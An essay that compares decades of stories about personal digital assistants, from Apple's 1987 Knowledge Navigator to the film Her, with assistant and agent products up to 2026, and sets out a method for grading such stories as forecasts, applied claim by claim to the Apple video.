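# How past stories about personal digital assistants compare with what happened

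## The stories and the products that followed

A digital assistant is software that people ask, in ordinary spoken or written language, to answer questions or carry out tasks. People described such software long before anyone could build it. Between 1987 and 2013, computer companies, scientists, a European Union advisory body, a novelist and a film director produced detailed accounts of software that would talk with its owner, know the owner's affairs and handle some of them. Products later delivered parts of this: a handheld organizer in 1993, voice control on a phone in 2011 and fluent conversation in 2022. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, each released consumer software that keeps working on a person's errands after they close the app.

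### Answering and acting

The industry uses the words "assistant" and "agent" loosely. When OpenAI launched its dots on September 29, 2026, its *Introducing dots* described them as both "always-on agents" and a proactive assistant. The words mean different things, though, and the old stories are hard to compare with real products until the words are defined. A personal assistant is software that answers one person's questions and carries out simple commands when asked. A personal agent is software that acts for one person on their accounts and devices, partly while they are away.

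When a colleague emails to move Thursday's meeting, someone with an assistant reads the message, asks the assistant what is in the calendar for Friday, decides, and dictates a reply for the assistant to send. The person starts every step. An agent with access to the mailbox and the calendar picks up the message when it arrives, checks Friday, works out what its owner would probably want to say and writes the answer. This example extends one in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), which says that an agent can "theoretically" handle the whole exchange. The qualification is fair, because Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, says that its agent stops for the owner's approval before it sends an email or buys anything.

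The two kinds of software differ in who supplies the steps and in whether anything keeps happening after the person puts the phone away. Both can act, since even a spoken command that sets an alarm changes something on the phone, but few people would call the software an agent because of that.

Khaokaew, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining Future Digital Assistants at Work*, described the assistants of their day (Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana) as responding to predefined commands such as "send text message". They met 40 workers in Australia every week for four weeks, went over the tasks each had just done, and asked how an imagined assistant could have helped. The workers described an assistant that could infer what to do from the context without waiting for a command. The answers of 40 people who were asked to imagine an assistant don't measure market demand, but the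 wish for software that acts unprompted is evidently not confined to the companies that sell it.

A third group of products falls between the two definitions. In *nanoMuse*, Liu, Liu and Zhang (2026) divide the history into assistants, from 2011, that "answered and waited", agents, from 2023, that did one task and stopped, and the personal agents of 2026. ChatGPT agent belongs with those that did one task and stopped. From July 17, 2025, a user could ask ChatGPT to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, and it would work through the necessary websites on its own computer (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Liu and colleagues write of such systems, "Every one of these acts for a task; none belongs to a person." Their definition of a personal agent is stricter than the one above because it also requires the software to keep a log of what it did and a list of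 the permissions it holds. They built an open-source rival to Muse, so they have an interest in where the lines fall, but their distinction between software that serves a task and software that serves a person is useful.

### The stories

Two older ideas underlie all the stories. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the memex, an imaginary desk that would store a person's books, records and letters on microfilm and let the owner link them into trails. In 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who both ran computing research for the US Defense Department in the 1960s, described OLIVER, a set of programs that would record what its owner did and cared about, and deal with a computer network on the owner's behalf.

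Nearly twenty years passed before a company put the idea on film. Apple's *Knowledge Navigator* is the best-known concept video, a film in which a company shows a product that does not yet exist as if it were in use. An actor played the helpful man on its screen, and no software produced the conversation. *Appearance*, McDonnell and Mutlu's 2021 survey of how designers have given such software a face, lists him among early visions that replayed recordings of human performers. Apple never sold a Knowledge Navigator, although Khaokaew and colleagues list it among the "products" of the 1980s and 1990s, next to AT&T's PersonaLink, a messaging network that customers could join.

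In order of appearance, the stories are these:

- 1987: *Knowledge Navigator*, Apple's concept video, in which a university professor prepares a lecture by talking to a man in a bow tie on the screen of a folding tablet, who also handles his calls.
- 1990: *Hyperland*, a BBC television film by the novelist Douglas Adams, who dreams that a software agent in human form (the actor Tom Baker) guides him through linked text, sound and pictures.
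- 1991: "The Computer for the 21st Century", a *Scientific American* article by Mark Weiser of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, which follows a woman named Sal through a morning in which her alarm clock offers coffee and small computers all around her keep her in touch with neighbors and colleagues.
- 1993: "You Will", a run of AT&T television advertisements that asked whether viewers had ever done something not yet possible, such as sending a fax from the beach, and told them that they would.
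- 1994: *Starfire*, a concept video from the computer maker Sun Microsystems, in which a manager at a car company in 2004 puts together a crucial presentation at a curved screen the size of a desk.
- 1995: two books, *Being Digital* by Nicholas Negroponte, founding director of the MIT Media Lab, who compared the software he expected to a well-trained butler, and *The Road Ahead* by Bill Gates of Microsoft, who expected software agents and a "wallet PC" to carry in the pocket.
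- 2001: "The Semantic Web", a *Scientific American* article by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, with James Hendler and Ora Lassila, in which a brother and sister have their software agents find a physical therapist for their mother and fit the appointments into their own calendars.
- 2001: *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, four short stories from an advisory group to the European Commission, in one of which a man wears a "Digital Me" that takes his calls in an imitation of his voice.
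- 2013: *Her*, a feature film by Spike Jonze, in which a man who writes other people's letters for a living falls in love with Samantha, the voice of his computer's operating system.

These works had very different purposes. Apple and Sun wanted to show where their engineering might lead, and AT&T was advertising. Weiser and Berners-Lee were making the case for research they were already doing. The European group wrote its scenarios to help the Commission decide what research to fund. Adams used jokes to explain hypertext to a television audience, and Jonze made a love story.

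All of them can nonetheless serve as narrative forecasts, meaning stories about the future that are read as predictions, whether or not their authors intended them that way. This reading is fairer to some works than to others. AT&T's advertisements told viewers flatly what was going to happen, so they can reasonably be checked against events. *Her* isn't presented as a prediction and never names its year, so it is less fair to hold it to a timetable Jonze did not offer. It is included because it goes further than the others into what living with such software might be like. Sal's morning is an awkward case for another reason. It has no single assistant, only a house and an office full of small computers, which Weiser thought was a better idea.

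These are also the stories people still cite, and nearly all are American or British. Many others must have been forgotten, and they may not have gone wrong in the same ways.

### The products

John Sculley, who ran Apple when it made *Knowledge Navigator*, also named the first wave of products. In January 1992 he used the phrase "personal digital assistant" for the small handheld computers that Apple and others were about to sell. Apple's, the Newton, went on sale the following year. The table below gives each product's first release date and what it could do at that point.

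| Date | Product | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| August 1993 | Newton MessagePad (Apple) | Read handwriting on a handheld screen and turn a note about lunch on Tuesday into a calendar entry |
| October 2011 | Siri (Apple) | Answer spoken questions, send texts and set reminders on an iPhone |
| November 2014 | Alexa (Amazon) | Play music, set timers and answer questions from a speaker across the room |
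| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Hold a written conversation on almost any subject and draft text |
| November 2025 | OpenClaw (open source) | Run on the owner's own computer, keep a memory between sessions and take instructions through ordinary chat apps |
| September 8, 2026 | Muse (Meta) | Send email, book travel, fill in web forms and carry on with longer projects in the background |
| September 14, 2026 | Siri AI (Apple) | Draw on the owner's personal information and what is on the screen, and take actions inside apps |
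| September 29, 2026 | dots (OpenAI) | Pursue several goals at once across the owner's apps and look for useful work without a request |

Apple dropped the Newton in 1998 and launched Siri in 2011. Siri and Alexa reached far more people than the Newton had, and they fit the definition of a personal assistant almost exactly, responding to a question or command and then waiting for the next one. ChatGPT made the conversation better but at first followed the same pattern. In 2022 it could write a good letter to a landlord but could not send it. Within months, programmers outside OpenAI began building tools that let models act. Liu and colleagues point to AutoGPT, which let the model prompt itself in an unattended loop, and Open Interpreter, which let a model write and run code on the user's machine.

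OpenClaw was among the first programs to move from doing tasks to serving one person. Liu and colleagues date a similar program, Hermes Agent from the company Nous Research, to July 2025, four months before OpenClaw. Users of both had to supply a computer or server for the agent to run on.

Large companies then took over that part of the job at almost the same time. Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026 as the "World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone", though ABC News reported that it was available only to adults in the United States. Because OpenClaw and Hermes Agent already existed, whether Muse was first depends on how much weight one gives to the rest of that description. Liu and colleagues do credit Muse, a competitor's product, as the first to assemble the pieces for one person. A new company named Today released an agent with a memory and a cloud computer on September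 15. Manus Cue, whose maker gives each agent an email address, a phone number and a wallet, came out on September 28, and OpenAI's dots followed a day later.

Apple released a different sort of product the same month. Apple (2026) had introduced Siri AI on June 8 as a "more capable and conversational assistant", and it released the software on September 14, still in beta, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026). More languages followed on October 26, according to Apple's list of announcements. "Assistant" seems the right word. Siri AI can act inside apps, which the Siri of 2011 could do only in a handful of fixed ways, but Apple presented it chiefly as help "in the moment", not as something that works overnight on its owner's behalf.

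Dots are closer to the other end. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent found the omission, prepared the invoice and held it until he approved it. At launch OpenAI offered dots only to subscribers on its Pro and Business Premium plans. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, attributed the limit partly to the amount of computing that dots use. On December 2, 2026 the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan and to subscribers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where regulatory approval had taken longer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists chores that include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and, once the owner agrees, requesting a refund on a television that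 has since gone on sale for $300 less.

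## How to grade a story as a forecast

How far the agents of 2026 bear out *Knowledge Navigator* depends a great deal on who does the grading and by what rules.

Grades of the same forecaster can differ widely, as they have for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 127 of his 147 predictions for that year (86 percent) as correct or essentially correct. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to judge the same predictions, and 42 percent of their verdicts were true or weakly true. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded a number of futurists in 2022, gave Kurzweil 7 percent on Wikipedia's list of his predictions for dates up to 2019.

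Most of that spread comes from choices the graders made before they looked at any facts. For others to be able to check a grade, the grader has to make those choices openly. It also helps to work in a fixed order: choose the stories, split each into claims, set the dates, grade what products can do and how many people use them, rate how hard each claim was, and then see whether another grader agrees.

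### Choosing stories and splitting them into claims

A claim is one checkable statement taken from a story, such as "the assistant screens phone calls". Graders have to choose stories before they can list claims, and the famous stories are a biased sample. People probably remember *Knowledge Navigator* in part because tablets and Siri came later. Concept videos that weren't followed by similar products are less well known.

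Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to get around this. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right about it, so he picked the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade their nonfiction. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction the three men wrote, and pulled out every prediction it could find. The choice of writers is clever, but a writer whose imagined worlds soon looked silly may have been less likely to join the Big Three.

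Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which he did not help make. Everyone on it who had made checkable predictions had a poor record, so he added some people he remembered as having been right. He admits that his choice of this second group was biased.

The nine stories in the list above have the same weakness, so their scores don't apply to all stories about assistants. But a grader can grade every claim a story makes about its assistant, including the ones nobody quotes. Kurzweil complained that one critic had listed three of his accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. His complaint was fair, and it applies equally to admirers who quote only the accurate predictions.

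Splitting a text into claims takes judgment. Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 has 63 paragraphs of predictions by Armstrong's count. Kurzweil first said that it contained 108 predictions and later 147, and Armstrong's volunteers received 172 statements. The number of claims affects the score because claims often depend on one another. As one reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out, if three statements depend on a fourth, and the fourth is false, one grader will record four misses and another will record one.

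Splitting a prediction can also give credit for easy claims. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, but wondered whether the second half deserved credit.

A workable rule is to split a sentence wherever each part could come true without the other. In the European Union's scenario, the "Digital Me" answers a man's calls and imitates his voice. Those are two claims, because software might do either one alone. The bow tie on Apple's on-screen helper is not a claim, since nothing he does depends on it. Each detail that a claim requires makes it less likely to come true as a whole, so a grader who lumps details together will be harsher than one who separates them.

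### Dates, capability and reach

The date shown is the year in which a story takes place, or by which it says something will happen. Many predictions have no date. Arb usually gave these the average time span of the same author's dated predictions, which is defensible when there are hundreds of predictions to average. For a single film such as *Her*, it would mean making up a date for Jonze, so undated stories have a blank in the date column and are not graded on timing.

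Grading a dated claim requires deciding how late it can come true and still count. Kurzweil counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. Armstrong allowed two extra years by telling the volunteers to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2011. Any such cutoff is arbitrary, so it seems better to grade every claim against one late date, December 2026, and to record any delay separately.

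A forecast also needs separate grades for what a product can do and how many people use it. Kurzweil predicted computer displays that would project images directly onto the eye. When critics marked this false, he replied that NEC and Brother were producing such displays in Japan, that the US Army had used them, and that his prediction "did not say that all displays would be this way". His defense holds up for what engineers could build, but the prediction doesn't describe life in 2009, when hardly anyone owned such a display. He also said that people "commonly used" three-dimensional chips, which have circuits stacked in layers. John Rennie objected in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that these were still a niche product, citing a market survey that expected them to reach only about 6 percent of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015.

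Each claim gets two grades. The capability grade is 2 if a product available outside the laboratory can do what the story showed, 1 if it can do part of it, and 0 if it can't do any of it. The reach grade is 2 if most adults in the country where the story takes place use such a product, 1 if a sizeable minority do, and 0 if few do. A tenth of adults is a reasonable cutoff for "few".

Vague wording is a harder problem. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky then helped to run, gives the example of a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000. Nobody can say what number would have been significant. The foundation notes that an imprecise forecast can still be judged if every reasonable reading gives the same result. When reasonable readings give different results, a grade of 1 is the natural choice. The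 drawback is that a story made entirely of vague claims would tend toward half marks without having said much.

A story's score is then simple arithmetic:

Score = points earned ÷ points possible

Suppose a story makes five claims, and their capability grades are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Its capability score is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. If the reach grades are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, its reach score is 20 percent. Averaging the two scores would hide the fact that engineers could build much of what the story showed but most people didn't use it.

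Timing has its own measure. Stretch is the number of years a thing took to arrive divided by the number of years the story allowed:

Stretch = (year of arrival − year of story) ÷ (date shown − year of story)

A function's stretch is the number of years it took to arrive divided by the number of years the story allowed. A function arrives in the first year that some product earns a capability grade of 2 for it. A story published in 1987 and set in 2011 allows 24 years, so a function that arrives in 2026, after 39 years, has a stretch of 39/24, or about 1.6. A stretch of 1 means the function arrived on time, and a higher stretch means it was late. A function that still hasn't arrived in 2026 will have a stretch of more than 1.6.

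Stretch penalizes stories that look only a little way ahead. Sun's *Starfire* came out in 1994 and shows 2004. If it had included the same function, arrival in 2026 would give a stretch of 32/10, or 3.2, although the function would be 22 years late, compared with 15 for the story from 1987. Delays also may not grow in proportion to the time allowed. If something that Kurzweil predicted in 1999 for 2009 arrived in 2019, it was ten years late and its stretch was 2. His predictions for 2019 would then be due in 2029 if he was always ten years early, and in 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he thought. Both patterns are plausible, and a grader who keeps all the dates can check for either.

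The grades go into a table with six columns.

| Column | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Story | Title, and the year it came out |
| Claim | One checkable statement, in plain words |
| Date shown | The year in which the story takes place or by which it promises the thing; blank if it names none |
| Capability grade | 2, 1 or 0, as of December 2026 |
| Reach grade | 2, 1 or 0, as of December 2026, in the country where the story takes place |
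| Stretch | The ratio above; "over" a figure if the thing has not arrived; blank if there is no date |

### Difficulty and second opinions

A forecaster can score well by making safe predictions, so each claim also gets a difficulty rating from 1 to 5 for how far it went beyond what informed people expected when the author made it. On Arb's version of the scale, a 1 was already generally known, a 2 was the expert consensus, a 3 was speculative but in line with existing trends, a 4 was ahead of the trend or unusually detailed, and a 5 had no trend behind it.

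Heinlein's record looks much worse when difficulty is taken into account. Leaving aside ambiguous cases, Arb judged 19 of his 60 predictions correct, or 32 percent, but only one of the 17 that it rated 4 or 5 for difficulty. Nearly everything he got right was easy, and Karnofsky notes that some of these were predictions that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. Asimov did about as well on difficult predictions, with 10 of 21 correct, as he did overall, with 23 of 52.

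Clarke did better on the difficult predictions, with 14 out of 24 correct against 129 out of 277. It would be strange if hard predictions really came true more often than easy ones. The sample is small, so this may be luck. A prediction may also look more impressive to a grader who knows it came true.

For that reason, difficulty can't safely be part of the score. Armstrong left it out and told his volunteers not to mark a statement down for being trivial, because much that seems obvious afterwards was not obvious at the time. Looking for the same idea in earlier sources is a better guard against hindsight. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with foreseeing in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to networks of libraries and databases. Rennie pointed out that the French government had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and that by 1987 people were using almost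 three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil's prediction was right, but it was much easier to make than it looks from the United States.

The last step is to have someone else do the grading. Armstrong's study of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 did this on the largest scale for its time. *Assessing Kurzweil: The Gory Details* describes the method. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them returned a total of 531 verdicts. Each worked through the 172 statements in a random order, for as long as they liked, and marked them from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The instructions told them to decide for themselves what words like "routinely" meant, to give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt, and to consider whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction.

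These nine people put 42 percent of their verdicts on the true side and 46 percent on the false side. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website and free to choose which statements to judge, graded the same chapter and returned 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Unlike the first group, it was not told to judge each statement apart from its neighbors, which may explain some of the difference. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies in how to judge predictions about AI.

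Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The graders agreed perfectly on only five statements, all of them false and most about virtual reality. They disagreed most about the claim that computing would be "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer would rarely matter. People easily agree on plain failures and argue mostly over partial successes described in loose language, which are common in old stories about assistants.

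A language model can also be the second grader. In 2025, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* gave language models a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The models had to find the predictions and score them 2, 1 or 0, as Arb had. Ten of Arb's 14 matched something the model found, and seven of those ten received the same score, so half of Arb's list matched on both prediction and score.

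The number of predictions extracted from a single text varied between runs, from 6 to 17 with GPT-4o and from 12 to 17 with the reasoning model o1. Spicer also adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is somewhat inflated. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but any grader still has to decide what counts as one prediction.

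A story with eight claims has 16 possible points, so changing one grade by one point moves its score by about six percentage points. Differences of that size between two stories mean very little, including in the tables that follow, which show a single grader's judgments.

### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Critics answered that nobody can foresee such things, so he wanted to know whether long-range prediction is hopeless. He found Asimov's predictions impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between, and concluded that the record looked "fine". The futurists Luu graded did much worse. Besides Kurzweil's 7 percent, Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent, and found several others too vague to score.

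Luu and Karnofsky differ partly because they mostly graded different people. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein come out well ahead of the futurists on his list, even under stricter rules. The rest of the gap comes from the grading rules, and some of it is easy to measure. Arb sorted predictions into correct, incorrect and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left the last group out of his percentages. Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. The table below recalculates Arb's totals in three ways.

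| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Ambiguous left out | Ambiguous given half credit | Ambiguous counted as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 45% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 34% | 28% |

The 2, 1, 0 scale produces the middle percentage, which is nearly the same as Karnofsky's. Counting every ambiguous case as a miss is a little stricter than Luu's rule, which would drop the truly ambiguous ones, but it lowers Asimov's score by only about ten points. The effect is larger in small samples. Of Asimov's ten predictions that were technical, difficult and dated, five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous, which comes to 83, 70 or 50 percent depending on the rule.

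None of this explains the gap between 42 percent and 7 percent. For Kurzweil, the important choice is how to grade a sentence that joins several claims with "and". He predicted that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted the books, rejected the rest and marked the whole sentence false. Graded as four separate claims, it would have scored one out of four. Luu also gave no credit for predictions that were a few years out and read words such as "most" literally. Under these rules he counted 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 with some debatable cases included.

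A grader must also decide which sentences count as predictions. Arb marked as correct an Asimov passage saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would have excluded it because nothing could have proved it false, and he seems to be right about this passage. Counting many such sentences rewards an author for hedging.

The two also disagree about how to combine verdicts. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 percent true, 12 weakly true, 10 undecided, 15 weakly false and 52 false. Karnofsky relied on these figures, which are shares of all 3,078 verdicts. Luu averaged the verdicts on each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 averages were closest to "true". He argued that the accuracy was closer to 3 percent than 12, and called the pooled figure meaningless because volunteers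 had chosen which statements to skip.

That goes too far, because 24 of the 34 volunteers judged every statement, and leaving out the four who had skipped around made no difference to the results. Averaging also has a bias, because a few dissenters can pull a statement away from either end of the scale. Only 32 of the 105 statements (30 percent) averaged out as firmly false, although 52 percent of the verdicts were "false". Kurzweil did badly on both the pooled figure, which is the chance that a typical volunteer called a typical statement true, and Luu's figure, which is the share of statements that nearly everyone called true.

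Luu's own work best demonstrates how much the grading rules matter. He graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004, and as written they scored 4.5 out of 9. When he gave credit for getting the general direction right, they scored between 7 and 8, or roughly 78 to 89 percent.

Luu's strict reading is right for someone who would have spent money on a prediction as it stood. Partial credit is better for judging whether a storyteller saw roughly what was coming, which is the more sensible question to ask about a film. The 2, 1, 0 scale is therefore closer to Karnofsky's approach. Anyone who prefers Luu's can count only the 2s. The imaginary story above, with grades of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, would then score 40 percent instead of 60.

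### Claims that a story only implies

Karnofsky told Arb to leave out fiction, so that the graders would judge the three authors on something other than what had made them famous. This also made the grading much easier. Few science fiction writers claim to predict anything, as Big Issue observes, and Asimov denied having any gift for it. He liked to tell how his story "Everest", in which nobody would ever climb the mountain, came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

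A story shows characters living with a technology rather than stating predictions about it as an essay does, so the grader has to decide which predictions a scene implies. Spicer named this difficulty as one of the two largest doubts about using language models more widely, since Asimov's article stated its predictions fairly openly and many texts do not.

The story around even a plain sentence can change its meaning. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Read alone, the sentence counts as correct, because the first satellite went up eight years later. But it belongs to a scene in which a couple talk about an elderly aunt who has moved to the moon and wants them to visit, so Arb's graders read it as a prediction of space travel for ordinary people and marked it wrong.

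Fiction also lets an author make a claim and disown it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, an imaginary interviewer from the future tells Kurzweil that his forecast about cancer drugs was too modest, because new treatments have stopped most forms of cancer from being major killers. Kurzweil replies that this was not a prediction he "was willing to make". Rennie called this having it both ways. A strict grader would ignore the interviewer's claim, but a reader in 1999 would probably have remembered it. The reasonable course is to grade what the story shows as working, whoever says it, and to mention the disclaimer next to the grade.

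Reach is the hardest thing to judge from a scene. AT&T's slogan "You will" comes close to claiming that most people would use what the ads showed. *Knowledge Navigator* follows one professor and doesn't show whether his neighbors own the same machine. Every claim still gets a reach grade, because it is useful to know how many people came to use such things, whatever the film meant. But a reach grade of 0 counts as an error only if the story stated or clearly showed that the thing was common.

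## Apple's Knowledge Navigator, claim by claim

*Knowledge Navigator* is a good story to grade first. It lasts a little over five minutes, so its main claims fit in one table, and its makers have written about what they intended.

*Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)* (Willison, 2024) calls the man in the bow tie Phil. When the professor opens his tablet, Phil tells him about his messages and appointments. The professor has to prepare a lecture and half remembers a paper on deforestation. Phil finds it, and the professor checks its predictions against newer data. A colleague then joins by video with her own model of the spreading Sahara, and they run the two models side by side on one timeline. As he leaves for lunch, the professor asks Phil to find out whether he can meet someone named Tom the next morning.

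### Six weeks and $60,000

Bud Colligan, who ran Apple's marketing to universities, paid for the film from his department's budget. In 2011 he wrote an account of it for Dubberly Design Office, the firm of Hugh Dubberly, the film's creative director. Steve Jobs had left Apple in 1985 to start NeXT, which was showing universities its unreleased products, and influential people in higher education were complaining that Apple had no vision of its own. Colligan wanted to answer them when John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, spoke in October 1987 at Educom, the main conference on computing in higher education. He took the idea from the last chapter of Sculley's new book, *Odyssey*, which described a "Knowledge Navigator" with two joysticks for navigating libraries of information.

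In *Making Knowledge Navigator*, Dubberly (2024) recalls that he wanted to build an interactive installation, but Sculley chose a film. The team had six weeks and about $60,000. Dubberly describes the work in an earlier account, reprinted from a book on design (Dubberly Design Office, 2007). The team first listed technologies with Mike Liebhold, an Apple researcher, and Doris Mitsch then wrote a script that showed them in use. Apple's product designers had a wooden model of the tablet made in little more than a week. The crew filmed for more than 12 hours in one day because they couldn't afford a second, and an artist used a video paint system to make the pictures on the computer's screen.

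"Intelligent agents" were on the list of technologies, but the team gave Phil a voice to solve a film-making problem. Dubberly explains that without someone to talk to, the professor would have sat in silence, pointing mysteriously at a screen. The team expected viewers to recognize the film as science fiction at once, because computers held conversations only in *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*.

Colligan writes that the audience at Educom liked the film although "it had nothing to do with our product strategy". Jean-Louis Gassée, Apple's head of products, was supposed to present the company's new product strategy at the Macworld trade show in January 1988. About two weeks beforehand he told Sculley that he would not be ready, so Colligan's team repeated the Educom presentation, with improved screen graphics in the film. The general public and most of the press therefore first saw *Knowledge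 Navigator* in the time set aside for Apple's real plans, which made it easy to mistake the film for product strategy. Reporters hailed it as the company's new vision, and *Fortune* later put Sculley on its cover holding the wooden model.

Contrary to some stories, George Lucas did not produce the film, and Apple's Cray supercomputer had no part in it. The role of Alan Kay, a computer scientist then at Apple, is less clear. Dubberly wrote in 2007 that Kay gave advice, but in his 2024 slides he wrote that Kay was not directly involved in the first film, though Kay's ideas were central to it. Dubberly also wrote in the slides that the name "Knowledge Navigator" came after the film was finished. That can be true only of the film's title, since Sculley's book had already used the name for the machine.

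Apple had no engineering schedule behind the film, so grading it as a broken promise is too harsh. Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *Intelligent assistant deja vu*, gave *Fortune* readers the misconception that matters most for grading, that Sculley had commissioned the film to show computers he assumed his engineers could deliver in the near future. Colligan and Dubberly both contradict this. Sculley did take the underlying technologies seriously, and his speech to teachers, published as *The Relationship Between Business and Higher Education*, was about hypermedia, simulation and artificial intelligence.

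### The year on the calendar

Nobody in the film says what year it is. Techdirt's *Did Apple Spill The Beans On Its New Voice Assistant Product* (2011) credits the writer Andy Baio with working it out. The professor's calendar shows September 16, and he wants a paper from about five years earlier that turns out to date from 2006, so the film is set in or around 2011. One press account says 2007, but that would make the paper only about a year old.

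The day and month are much less informative. A commenter on Techdirt's article pointed out that September 16, 2011 was a Friday, but the film's calendar shows a Wednesday. September 16 fell on a Wednesday in 1987, when the team was rushing to finish the film for October, so an artist probably copied that year's calendar.

The film is therefore set in 2011, 24 years after it came out. Sculley was vaguer in *Odyssey*, where he expected such a machine early in the twenty-first century.

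### Seven claims

The table shows grades for the film's main claims. It replaces the standard table's story and date columns, which would be the same in every row, with a column naming the first product to earn a capability grade of 2. The difficulty ratings are for 1987.

| Claim | Difficulty | First product to do it in full | Capability | Reach | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation that survives interruption | 4 | ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
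| A human face on the screen that talks with the user | 3 | HeyGen's interactive avatars, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Screening of messages and calls | 3 | Google's Call Screen, 2018 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Finding a half-remembered paper | 2 | Google Scholar, 2004 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Combining two universities' simulations | 4 | None yet | 1 | 0 | over 1.6 |
| A video call with shared data | 2 | Microsoft NetMeeting, 1997 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
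| A folding touch tablet | 3 | Royole FlexPai, 2018 | 2 | 0 | 1.3 |

The film scores 13 of 14 points for capability (93 percent) and 6 of 14 for reach (43 percent). The reach grades are estimates, since surveys rarely cover functions this narrow. Zeros for reach don't count as errors, because the film makes no claim about reach.

Several of the dates are debatable, including the one for conversation. Dubberly's slides match the film's agent with both Siri in 2011 and ChatGPT in 2022. Using Siri's date would give a stretch of 1.0, but the professor in the film can interrupt the agent and change the subject, which is much more than Siri offered in 2011. ChatGPT at first worked only in writing. Willison saw a resemblance to the film in OpenAI's 2024 video introducing GPT-4o, a model built for live speech. The voice mode that followed let people interrupt it mid-sentence, which makes 2024 the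 more reasonable date.

It is hard to say when the Navigator's on-screen face became real, because companies had been putting talking characters on screens for decades. By 2024, several firms, including the video software company HeyGen, sold lifelike characters that could hold a live conversation. Few people have wanted one as the face of an assistant. Siri has never had a face, and *AppleInsider* notes with some relief that it "does not stare you down".

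Call screening also arrived in stages. In 2009, Google Voice transcribed voicemail and asked callers for their names. Call Screen, available on Google's Pixel phones from 2018, also asked callers why they were calling and showed the owner their answers, which is close to what Phil does.

The video call was the safest claim. The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had demonstrated one with a shared screen in 1968, and Dubberly lists that demonstration among the early work behind the film. By 1997, Microsoft's free NetMeeting program let two people see each other and work on the same document. Dubberly's slides list Skype and Google Docs as the equivalents, both with the date 2006. Even with those dates, the stretch is 0.8, so the technology still arrived early.

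The tablet would have been on time without the fold, since Apple released the iPad in 2010. The fold took eight more years.

Only the simulations are still missing, and iPhylo's *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)* (2017) makes a good case that the film is really about them. The scientist who writes the blog observed that by 2017 a search engine could find a half-remembered paper, but a reader still couldn't open the paper's model, add newer data and run it again. Two colleagues also couldn't bring separate models into a call and have them line up automatically. The scientist added that anyone who had tried to get usable data out of a published paper would know how far off this was.

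A coding agent can now write the software to run two models on one timeline, provided that both researchers have shared their code and data. In the film this takes seconds during a call, and nobody seems to sell a product that does that. A grade of 1 seems right, though someone willing to wait a few minutes for a coding agent could reasonably give 2, which would make the film's capability score perfect.

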